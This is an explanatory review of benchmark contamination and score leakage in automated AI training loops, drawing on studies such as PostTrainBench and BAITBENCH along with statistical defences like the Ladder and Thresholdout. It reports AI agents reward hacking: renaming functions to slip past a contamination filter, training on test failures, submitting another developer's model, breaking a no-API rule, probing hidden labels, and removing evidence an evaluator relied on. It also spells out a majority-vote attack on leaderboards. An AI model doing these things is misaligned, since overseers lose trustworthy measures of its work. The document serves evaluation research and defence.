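That renaming would have defeated a filter that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to keep HumanEval out of its own training data. The filter rejected any text that defined one of more than 70 listed functions from the benchmark. It matched a function's name only when an opening bracket came immediately after it, so a name ending in `_custom` would pass. The list probably covered only about half of HumanEval's 164 problems.

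The third route was to generate training data from failures on the test or from its evaluation files. Opus 4.6 examined the BFCL items that the model it was training got wrong, by sample number, and wrote examples to fix those failures. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's evaluation files to learn which themes came up and what earned marks, then wrote training data to match. The meta agent that learned about status code R7 from a failure report used test information in a similar way, but here the information goes into the model's weights. Because the training examples are newly written, a search of the training set for copied questions might find nothing.

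The fourth route was an intermediate dataset. Opus 4.6 trained a model on CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval. An agent can easily do this by accident, because the dataset's name doesn't indicate any connection to HumanEval.

A small experiment by Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, shows how much an agent can gain from cheating. They ran PostTrainBench's HumanEval task without the rules against specific kinds of cheating, and the agent cheated in four of five runs. With two hours to train Qwen3-1.7B, the one run without cheating scored 4.3%, and two with cheating scored 86.0% and 99.4%. They saw no cheating in four runs with the rules. The rules probably help, but the runs differed in length and base model, and nine runs are too few to show how much.

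Agents in PostTrainBench broke other rules too, sometimes after hours of failure. Kimi K2.5 couldn't get usable output from Qwen3-1.7B, so it submitted the developer's finished version of the model instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it must not use OpenAI's API to generate training data, then did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then.

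### A "train" split that contained the test

Contamination can be unintentional. The BFCL data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, include a subset called "train". Developers normally use that name for data that anyone may train on, but this subset contains the evaluation items. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often did not detect this. Across its 12 ten-hour BFCL runs, Rank and colleagues found violations with three of the four base models.

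They describe this as reward hacking, which they define broadly as raising the score by any means other than improving the model's abilities. Whether the agent knew it was using test data doesn't matter to someone reading the score, but it matters for prevention, because an agent can't obey a rule against using test data it doesn't recognise. Renaming the subset would have been a better fix than a stricter prompt.

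The problem also affects how much we can trust one of the study's most striking results. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's post-trained version. The judge must have cleared that run, or the run would have received the base score. The result therefore depends on the judge being right about an agent that had repeatedly trained on the test for this benchmark.

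### What agents could learn without breaking the rules

Rank and colleagues say they scored the finished models on a "held-out test set", but the agents could use the same benchmark throughout the ten hours. The agents' instructions invited them to query it with the supplied evaluation script and suggested using a smaller sample for faster results.

In one run, Opus 4.5 used the script on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems. Its first successfully trained model scored 28.7%, so it trained another, which scored 37.3%, and submitted that one. The agent broke no rules, but it had already tested its final model on nearly the whole benchmark before submitting it. The judge's instructions also allowed agents to look at test questions if they didn't train on them.

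HumanEval was therefore serving as a development set, apart from the ban on training on its items. This makes the third route hard to police. An agent might read the questions its model failed, notice that many involve probability, and download a general collection of probability problems. A human developer would do the same with a development set, and the judge would have little reason to object. But if the agent writes new problems that closely follow the failed ones, the judge should flag it. The rules set no clear boundary between these two cases.

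Giving agents a separate development set would solve most of this. It would be easy for GSM8K, which has its own training split, but harder for AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

### Do more capable agents cheat more?

Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be better at finding ways to cheat, and that cheating will become harder to detect as agents improve. Opus 4.6's methods support part of this, since renaming functions and analysing individual failures take more skill than downloading a test.

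The numbers provide little support for a general link between performance and cheating. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, a rate of 14%. Kimi K2.5, which averaged only 10.3% on the benchmark, cheated on four different benchmarks. Each run targets one benchmark, so Kimi cheated in at least 4 of its 28 runs, or at least 14%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall, with 21.6%, and had no flags.

Opus 4.6's flags were also concentrated on one task, with eight of the 12 on HumanEval. It had 12 HumanEval runs, including three with SmolLM3, which it never contaminated. If each flag came from a different run, Opus 4.6 contaminated eight of its other nine HumanEval runs and only four of its 72 runs on the remaining benchmarks. This looks more like a habit specific to HumanEval than a general tendency, and it means that the 84 runs provide much less evidence than 84 independent runs would.

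The judge also makes the comparison less reliable. It reads the code that an agent leaves behind, so it will easily catch an agent that admits to overfitting in a comment, but it is more likely to miss one that conceals its methods. In an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own code, one candidate raised its score by removing evidence that its evaluator relied on. If stronger agents hide cheating better, the flag counts understate the link between cheating and capability. The judge may also flag agents that didn't cheat, because it was instructed to classify data as disallowed if it couldn't tell whether they overlapped with the test.

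Errors by the judge could change the ranking. If the judge missed one HumanEval run that scored 99% when honest training would have reached 40%, a leading agent's overall average would rise by about half a point. Only 1.6 points separate Opus 4.6 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correct flags distort the ranking in the other direction, because a flagged run is reset to the base model's score, which doesn't measure what the agent could have achieved honestly. These resets probably explain why Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% on HumanEval while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 42.4%.

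### Planted shortcuts

Prasad and colleagues built BAITBENCH to measure how often agents take a shortcut when the researchers know exactly what it is. It has three prediction tasks on synthetic tables with 50 numeric columns. The agent gets training data and a public test set, then repeatedly edits a program to improve its public score. The researchers then score the final program on a hidden set with the shortcut removed.

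In the first task, several rows come from the same source, such as a user or device, and each row carries that source's identifier. The value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b + noise,

where x is the row's 50 features, β is a fixed set of weights that a model can learn, and b is an offset specific to the source. The features contain no information about b. But every source in the public test also has four rows in the training data, so a program can average those four values and use the result as its prediction.

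The three terms account for about 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance in y. A perfect model of the features would have a typical error of 0.77 standard deviations (the square root of 0.6). Averaging the four training rows cuts this to about 0.5 on the public test but does not help on the hidden set, where every source is new.

In the second task, the training data contains hidden near-copies of each test row, with the same target value. In the third, the labels are assigned at random with even odds, so no legitimate method can reliably beat 50%, and the agent should report that it found nothing to learn.

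Seven agents each had 180 runs. Half of the runs included a warning not to count improvements that came from leakage, duplication, overlapping sources or similar shortcuts. These are the shares of runs in which two judge models found reward hacking, averaged over the judges:

| Agent | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
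| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Across both conditions, the rate was 82.5% for overlapping sources, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

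"Reward hacking" is a harsh term for some of this behaviour. An agent without the warning was told to minimise its error on the public test, and its data included the identifiers. A company that forecasts sales for existing customers would want to use each customer's history, and the agent was not told that its program would later face only new sources. The runs with the warning are better evidence of reward hacking, because those agents were explicitly warned about overlapping sources and duplication.

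In the smallest datasets, agents also had little to work with besides the shortcuts. With 100 rows, the first two tasks contain only 20 distinct sources or groups of near-copies, which is too few to estimate 50 weights. Across all three tasks, the rate was 70.7% with 100 rows and 47.9% with 100,000.

The two judges agreed on 681 cases of reward hacking, and in 59.3% of them the agent had named the specific shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. Some agents took the shortcut both with and without the warning. Among these matched runs, the share that openly called the method invalid rose from 9.7% without the warning to 26.5% with it.

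Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the hacking rate was 56.3% when agents were asked to do this and 55.6% when they were not. In an earlier pilot on PostTrainBench, agents cheated in two of three runs without an instruction to log their experiments and in none of three runs with it, but six runs were too few to rely on.

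The evidence for these rates is fairly good, although they depend on AI judges. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third from a different model family put the overall rate at 59.5%, close to the original 57.1%. Each of the original judges agreed with a human reviewer on 19 of 25 mostly difficult cases. On the coin-flip task, the median drop from public to hidden accuracy was 25 points in runs judged to be hacking and half a point in the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts, but the 25-point drop does show that the public gains in those runs were not real.

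Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in 62.2% of its BAITBENCH runs, which weakens any inference from its clean record on PostTrainBench. The results don't settle how capability relates to the rate of taking the shortcut. Opus 4.6 again had the highest rate, but Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller Gemini model, had a slightly higher rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Building safeguards into the workflow

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that restricts the agent to proposing datasets, prompts for generating more data, and ways of mixing the data. A fixed workflow checks these choices and runs the training, so the agent doesn't write its own training code.

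The workflow makes it harder to load the test set or paste test items into a script. It rejects HealthBench data that contain the official marking criteria, the model answers or the marker fields that identify test material. It trains only from the assigned base model, so an agent can't submit someone else's model. It also records a digital fingerprint of every data source, so an auditor can later check exactly what went into a model.

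The workflow also has a safe version of the third route, in which an agent can generate training data from its model's mistakes only if they come from a source separate from the target test. In one run aimed at GPQA, the model answered 500 questions from ARC, a different science test, and got 97 wrong. The workflow produced corrected solutions for 96 of them and used these as training data. The agent learned about the model's weaknesses in science without looking at its GPQA failures.

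The safeguards only partly block the fourth route. For most benchmarks, the workflow checks whether a dataset has the right format and usable answers, but the listed safeguards don't include a search for overlap with test items. A public dataset with reworded test questions could therefore pass. The agents also generate problems in the style of each benchmark, which could produce the kind of shallow generalization seen with MuSR.

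Agents still got high scores under the restrictions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and Qwen3-4B as the base model, Liu and colleagues got an average of 53.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 40.8% for PostTrainBench's open-ended setup. Their BFCL scores were between 88% and 94% across two Qwen base models and two agents. This suggests that a small model can reach that level without training on the test, which makes the earlier 89% for Gemma more believable. The study compares scores, not rates of cheating, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards reduced cheating.

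Test scores still guided the search. After each trial, the system scored the model on half of each benchmark (50 of 245 items for HealthBench) and used the result to choose the next trial and the final model. The reported score covered the whole benchmark, including the items used for the search. In the four runs that targeted all six benchmarks, the average final score was only 0.2 points lower than the average search score. If the search used the same half every time, the score on the unused half was only about 0.4 points lower than on the half used for the search. Runs of 8 to 17 trials gave little opportunity to overfit, and a longer search could produce a larger gap.

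Mistakes can also spread within this system, because datasets generated in one trial become available to later ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment by Roesner and Kohno. An improver worked on a benchmark with some poisoned tasks and added an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on unrelated tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

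## How scores and promotion decisions reveal a hidden test

Any feedback on a candidate depends on the hidden tasks, so it leaks some information about them even if the evaluator never reveals the tasks themselves. How much it leaks depends on whether the improver sees a result for each task, a total score, or only whether the candidate replaced the current system.

### How much information feedback carries

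A message that could have been any one of M equally likely messages carries log₂ M bits of information. On a hidden test of 500 pass/fail tasks, this sets an upper limit for each kind of feedback:

| Feedback in each round | Possible messages | Bits per round | Bits over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on every task, for one candidate | 2⁵⁰⁰ | 500 | 50,000 |
| Total score of one candidate | 501 | 9.0 | 897 |
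| Which of four candidates won, or none | 5 | 2.3 | 232 |

The improver usually learns less than this. If it already expects a candidate to pass about 60% of the tasks, the exact score gives it only about 5.5 bits, because scores far from 60% were already unlikely. A failure report can carry much more than 500 bits, since it may include the expected answer.

The harm from leaking one bit depends on the task. One bit gives the whole answer to a yes-or-no question, but knowing that a candidate failed a bug-fixing task doesn't reveal the fix. Even so, per-task results for ten candidates show which candidate does best on each task, and an improver could use them to build a system that recognises the tasks and switches to the best candidate for each.

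Promotion decisions alone can reveal a lot about a hidden test. In a loop like Sun and colleagues', with eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, an improver that learned only which candidate won each round, if any, could receive up to 634 bits of information, more than a complete list of pass/fail results on 500 tasks would provide.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

The bias from picking the highest score grows with the number of candidates, even if the improver never learns the scores. Suppose that 100 candidates would all pass 60% of tasks in the wider population. On a sample of 500 tasks, each measured score has a standard error of

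√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points.

The largest of 100 independent normal errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above zero, so the best candidate will appear to pass about 65.5% of tasks, 5.5 points too high. The excess would be 3.4 points with 10 candidates and 7.1 with 1,000, which means the first few candidates account for much of it.

Errors are rarely independent when the candidates are versions of one system. A sample that happens to contain many easy tasks raises every candidate's score but doesn't change which one wins. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates can produce a lucky winner. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ, the excess is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent.

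Two unrelated candidates that each pass 60% of tasks would get different results on 48% of them. Two versions of one agent with slightly different prompts might differ on only 12%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between their results. The best of 100 such versions would appear 2.7 points better than it is, compared with 5.5 points for the best of 100 unrelated candidates.

An improver can also deliberately exploit luck. In the study of automated alignment researchers by Chen and colleagues, 26 of the 39 attempts flagged as cheating re-ran the same model in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Re-running can raise a score because the benchmarks averaged only about 200 examples, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. One re-run of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard,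 and no other kind of cheating did.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It has no fixed answers to memorise, but the votes are noisy, so if a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score has the same upward bias.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the operators let a few developers test variants privately and withdraw any scores they didn't want to publish. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would, on average, score about two standard errors above its true level. Meta's variants probably differed in quality. If so, choosing the highest-scoring one also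 brought a real gain, and we can't use this figure to work out how much luck inflated any published rating. Singh and colleagues supported their argument with simulations and by submitting private variants of their own. They also point out that the version on the leaderboard wasn't guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

Testing on the Arena also gives developers data, because each comparison can show them a real user's prompt and which answer won. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained models on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from 0 to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

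That is a large effect, but it isn't clearly leakage. A model that learns what Arena users ask and which answers they like becomes more useful to them, though not necessarily more capable in general.

Several members of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in few comparisons. The leaderboard's operators committed in a December 2024 policy to showing models at a consistent rate, but the team reports that disparities continued. The team accepts that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release.

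Private testing inflates the final rating if votes cast before the developer chose a variant still count, because some of the luck that helped that variant get chosen stays in the published rating. If only later votes count, that luck doesn't carry over, and the private phase amounts to a development set.

### An attack that uses only scores

An improver can gain much more by combining the information in many scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrated this with an attack on machine learning competitions, where competitors get the test items without the correct labels, submit a list of predicted labels and see how many were right. The attacker doesn't need to look at the items at all. With 1,000 yes-or-no items and 250 submissions, a slightly strengthened version works like this:

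1. Submit 250 lists of random labels and record the scores.
2. Invert every label in each list that scored below 50%, so that a list that was 49% correct becomes 51% correct.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the 250 lists.

The scores in step 1 scatter around 50% with a standard error of 1.6 points. After step 2, the average list is about 51.3% correct. That is a tiny advantage, but the vote adds up 250 of them. On a typical item, about 128 of the 250 votes will be correct, with a standard deviation of about 8. For k submissions and n items, the expected score of the majority vote is approximately

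Φ(√(2k / πn)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = 250 and n = 1,000, this gives Φ(0.40), or about 65%. On new items the same procedure would score 50%, because the lists contain no knowledge of the subject. The whole 15-point gain is leakage bias.

The attack needs only one bit from each score, whether it was above or below 50%. Someone who knew 250 of the labels and guessed the rest would score 62.5% on average, so 250 scores can be slightly more useful than 250 leaked labels.

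Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that score below half, which would give about 61% in this example. They tested it on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard. The final list scored well above chance on those 4,000 but only at chance on the other 8,000. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as the competition website Kaggle did, gave no real protection. Their proof covers any rounding finer than about 1.6 points on a test of 4,000 labels.

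A bigger test makes this attack harder. The bias grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items, so the attacker would need 25,000 submissions to reach 65% on a test of 100,000 items.

### Test labels recovered by Anthropic's agents

AI agents have since recovered test labels more directly. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat tasks. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods.

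*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed their prediction on only one test item and checked which choice scored higher. In a task with two possible labels, this reveals the correct one. The agents first identified the five items they were least sure about and then extracted those labels, so they didn't use submissions on items they would probably have got right anyway.

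Five labels are unlikely to account for a score of 0.97, and Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup. A more serious problem is that test scores guided the whole search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions essentially turned their test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation of models. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

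Results on other tasks give a better idea of how much of the improvement was real. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers adjusted the methods' settings for the new tasks, so these scores may be slightly too high. When they tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. These results are good evidence that the agents found at least one useful method, but weak evidence that 0.97 accurately measures its usefulness.

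Chen and colleagues do not list label recovery among the confirmed kinds of cheating in their later study. The agents in that study submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't change one answer at a time.

### Evidence from old benchmarks

Few researchers attack their own benchmarks, and ordinary reuse of a test set seems to do much less harm than an attack. Much of the evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers had compared models on the same public test sets for years.

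In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models, with smaller drops for newer models. This pattern makes adaptive overfitting, in which models come to fit a test because researchers repeatedly use its results to choose the next model, a less likely explanation for the drops. Researchers had developed the newer models after more years of feedback from the old test, so adaptive overfitting would probably have made their drops larger.

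*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated the experiment with ImageNet, a much larger collection. Accuracy fell again, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to more than one extra point on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting hadn't caused the drops.

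For a claim of capability gain, how the differences between models changed matters more than the drop. The optimism gap is the improvement on a reused test minus the improvement on fresh tasks. It was negative in these replications, meaning the old tests understated progress. This is strong evidence that years of reuse need not exaggerate gains, at least for image classifiers on large test sets.

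Kaggle competitions provide another check. Competitors see scores on a public leaderboard, while a private leaderboard, based on other test items, stays hidden until the end. A 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues compared the two leaderboards in more than a hundred competitions. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to the literature review in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to one competition and found that the leading entries scored slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the private one.

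*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) charts the exceptions, the competitions with the largest average differences between public and private scores. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a challenge to detect the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one.

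The results are generally good partly because competitors' models resemble each other. When Blum and Hardt split the test data in different ways, the scores of the top 50 submissions rose and fell together. Because their errors were correlated, a submission was less likely to win by luck. Bertran and colleagues cite a proof by Mania and colleagues that a reused test stays more reliable when models make similar predictions. Blum and Hardt also suggest another reason, which is that a competitor who only checks whether a new submission clearly beats the previous best uses very little of the information in the scores.

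### Can a short description explain a good model?

Bertran and colleagues tested a related explanation on AI research agents. They suspected that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details that fit only the test.

Suppose that a system can depend on a hidden test only through a message chosen from M possible messages. At most M different systems could then result, and the possibilities don't depend on the hidden answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these systems has a measured error rate within

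√[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

of its true error rate on a test of n items. A short message allows fewer possible systems, so there are fewer chances for one of them to fit the test by luck.

In the main experiment, an "explorer" agent running Claude Opus repeatedly changed a training program and received a validation score for each model. Another agent compressed the best strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A "reproducer" then got only that prompt and the training data, without the explorer's code or the validation set. For one task, the whole prompt named a small language model to fine-tune and a few settings, such as the learning rate and batch size.

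The team used eight datasets, including image classification, census data and language modelling. With 32-token prompts, reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of the 41 points where it had reached a new best score. The explorer's results on a holdout set also stayed close to its validation results, which is more direct evidence that it hadn't overfitted.

The 38 matches are less impressive than they look. A reproducer counted as matching if the explorer's score was at most 5% higher in relative terms, which can exceed 4 points at high accuracies. On two datasets, SST-2 (film-review sentiment) and Folktables (income from census records), reproducers with an empty prompt scored 91.1% and 79.2% on the holdout set. Final validation accuracies in a separate experiment with restricted feedback were 94.3% and 81.9%, so even an empty prompt would probably have counted as a match. But on a synthetic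 gene-expression dataset, the empty prompt scored only 61.8% against 74.9%, so the instructions clearly mattered there.

A short prompt can also hold more information than it seems to. A 32-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry about 530 bits, for which the formula would allow an error of about 20 points on 5,000 test items. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because real prompts use a much smaller set of familiar choices.

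The experiment with restricted feedback supports their explanation better. The explorer was told only whether each model had improved on the previous best, and it did at least as well on all eight datasets as explorers given exact scores. It could record at most seven improvements in 50 attempts. About 14 million sequences of answers could lead to the seventh improvement, equivalent to 24 bits. This limits the error to 4.7 points on 5,000 items, and a tighter calculation for classification tasks lowered the limit to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

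To check that their method could detect overfitting, the team gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64. But the agents had trained directly on validation examples, in one case with a validation set of only 200 images. The experiment is therefore a good test for blatant cheating, but weak evidence about whether short prompts would reveal the subtler overfitting that comes from scores alone.

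The results also don't transfer easily to benchmarks for AI agents, which often have a few hundred tasks. With 500 items instead of 5,000, the general guarantee for the seventh improvement would allow an error of about 15 points. Most of the datasets were public and well known, so Claude may already have known some of the data or which methods work on them. Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating the work on data collected after the model's training cutoff.

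### Validation and test scores in agent benchmarks

Some benchmarks for research agents let researchers compare the score an agent optimises with its score on hidden data. In *MLE-bench* (2024), agents complete 75 Kaggle competitions offline. An agent typically relies on a validation score while searching for a solution, and a separate test determines whether its final submission would have earned a medal. An agent that reported its best validation score as its result could therefore overstate its progress.

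*AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points. *AIRA_2* attributes the difference to agents gaming the scores they report themselves, and to using the same validation set to guide the search and choose the winner. Bugs add to the problem because a search that keeps the highest-scoring submission will tend to keep one whose score is inflated by a bug.

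The 9 to 13 points can't be attributed to overfitting alone, because choosing by test score favors lucky submissions and would raise the medal rate even if the agent had never overfitted its validation set. In *MLE-bench*, extra attempts roughly doubled the success rate of OpenAI's o1-preview, from 16.9% of competitions with one attempt to 34.1% when success on any of eight attempts counted. To separate luck from overfitting, researchers would need another test that played no part in choosing the submission.

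Scores can also drop from development to hidden cases because the hidden cases are harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, deals with this by comparing the agents' drop with the drop for fixed reference designs on the same data. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' scores dropped by 0.107 more than those of the best-known designs (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set, so there is only moderate evidence that the agents had fitted their designs to the development cases.

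In one example from the benchmark's failure analysis, an agent was asked to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python language. It built shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the core interpreter, then measured speed only on those programs. The researchers examined the seven tasks where development scores were worst at identifying the best attempt. In five of them, the main failure was that the agent hadn't tested its work on cases like the hidden ones.

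More rounds of feedback don't always widen the gap between development and test results. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tests machine learning methods developed by agents in both the setting used during development and a different one. For most models, especially the stronger ones, the gap was smaller for the final submission than for the first. However, the agents usually failed to match the best human methods, so they may still have been correcting basic weaknesses that affected both settings. Overfitting could matter more once those easy improvements run out.

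## Statistical rules for reusing a hidden test

Scoring every candidate on new tasks is the surest protection against adaptive overfitting, but good tasks take a lot of work to write. Researchers have therefore developed rules that let an evaluator use one hidden test many times. These rules limit what the improver learns from each result, require stronger evidence before a candidate is promoted, or both.

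### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, only requires stronger evidence for each promotion. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,600 tests, with eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, and accepts a 5% chance of making any false promotion. The correction divides the 5% equally among the tests, so a candidate needs a p-value below 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5% even if the tests are correlated.

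The Bonferroni correction works only if the improver designed each candidate without information from the test. The majority-vote attack on leaderboards violates this condition. In the earlier example, the attacker combined 250 random lists of labels into a final list that scored about 65% on 1,000 items, though it reflected no real knowledge. With 251 tests, the correction requires a p-value below 0.0002. The final list passes easily because its score is more than nine standard errors above 50%.

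Bonferroni fails here because it counts only the lists the attacker submitted and ignores those the attacker might have submitted. The 250 bits of feedback could have led to 2²⁵⁰ different final lists, and the hidden labels determined which one the attacker built. If the evaluator corrects for all these possibilities, a standard bound requires the final list to score about 80%, and the attack fails. The evaluator can greatly reduce the number of possibilities by releasing less information.

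### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt, who demonstrated the attack, also proposed a defence called the Ladder, which shows a competitor a new score only if it beats their previous best by more than a fixed step. Suppose the step is 1 point and the competitor's best score is 71%. If the next submission scores 71.6%, the leaderboard stays at 71%, and the competitor learns only that the submission didn't beat 71% by more than a point. If it scores 72.4%, the leaderboard changes to 72%, because the Ladder also rounds each score to a whole number of steps.

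A score can rise by a full step only a limited number of times, so in a long search most submissions get the same answer as the one before. This leaves relatively few possible sequences of answers. Blum and Hardt count them and correct for them all, so their guarantee holds however the competitor chooses submissions. For k submissions and n test items, the error in the displayed best score is at most of the order of

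(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k.

Blum and Hardt's guarantee is weak for tests of realistic size. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, it allows an error of about 16 percentage points, even with the best choice of step. The Ladder did much better in their experiments, which used a version that sets the step automatically by requiring a statistically significant improvement. The attack produced only a small bias, and on real submissions to a Kaggle competition the Ladder's leaderboard did not differ significantly from Kaggle's own.

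The main drawback is that the feedback doesn't show small improvements, so a developer whose changes each add half a point gets no confirmation until several have accumulated. However, the agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiment did well with similar feedback.

A competitor can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each account gets its own sequence of answers. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. AI agents that submit separately and share notes would cause the same problem unless the evaluator treats them as one competitor.

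### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a rule that returns a score for every candidate but usually takes it from the development set. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works like this:

1. Score the candidate on both the development set and the hidden test.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, return the development score. The algorithm adds a little random noise to the threshold.
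3. If they differ by more, return the hidden score with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 2 points. If a candidate scores 71% on the development set and 70% on the hidden test, the improver receives the answer 71%. It already knew that score, so it learns only that the hidden test score is close to it. A candidate that scores 78% on the development set and 70% on the hidden test has probably overfitted the development set. The improver might then receive the answer 70.3%, which uses up one unit of the budget.

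The noise makes each answer almost equally likely whether or not any particular item is in the hidden test. This property, called differential privacy, makes it hard for an improver to fit its candidates to individual items, whose influence it can't detect.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the candidate's true score until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the test. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of candidates that overfit can grow only with the square of the test's size.

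The theorem also requires a test of about 69 million items to answer 1,000 queries to within 5 points with 95% confidence and a budget of 10 disagreements. Worst-case proofs often have loose constants, and a much smaller test may work well in practice, but the user would then be relying on experience rather than the theorem.

Thresholdout also suits some improvers better than others. An agent that writes facts about development tasks into its harness will do much better on those tasks than on hidden ones, so it could exhaust the budget quickly. The same would happen if the hidden tasks were harder, because the algorithm treats a difference in difficulty the same way as overfitting.

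### Testing each promotion

An automated loop mainly has to decide whether to replace the current system, which doesn't require an accurate score for every candidate. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats this decision as a series of bets. The evaluator runs both systems on the same tasks and ignores every task on which they get the same result. It starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the candidate passes, and halves it each time only the current system passes. The evaluator promotes the candidate if the wealth reaches 20.

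Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the total reaches 20.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so 1,600 useless candidates could produce up to 80 false promotions on average. The theorem also doesn't cover candidates that the improver designed using earlier results on the same tasks, as ZayxShawn acknowledges.

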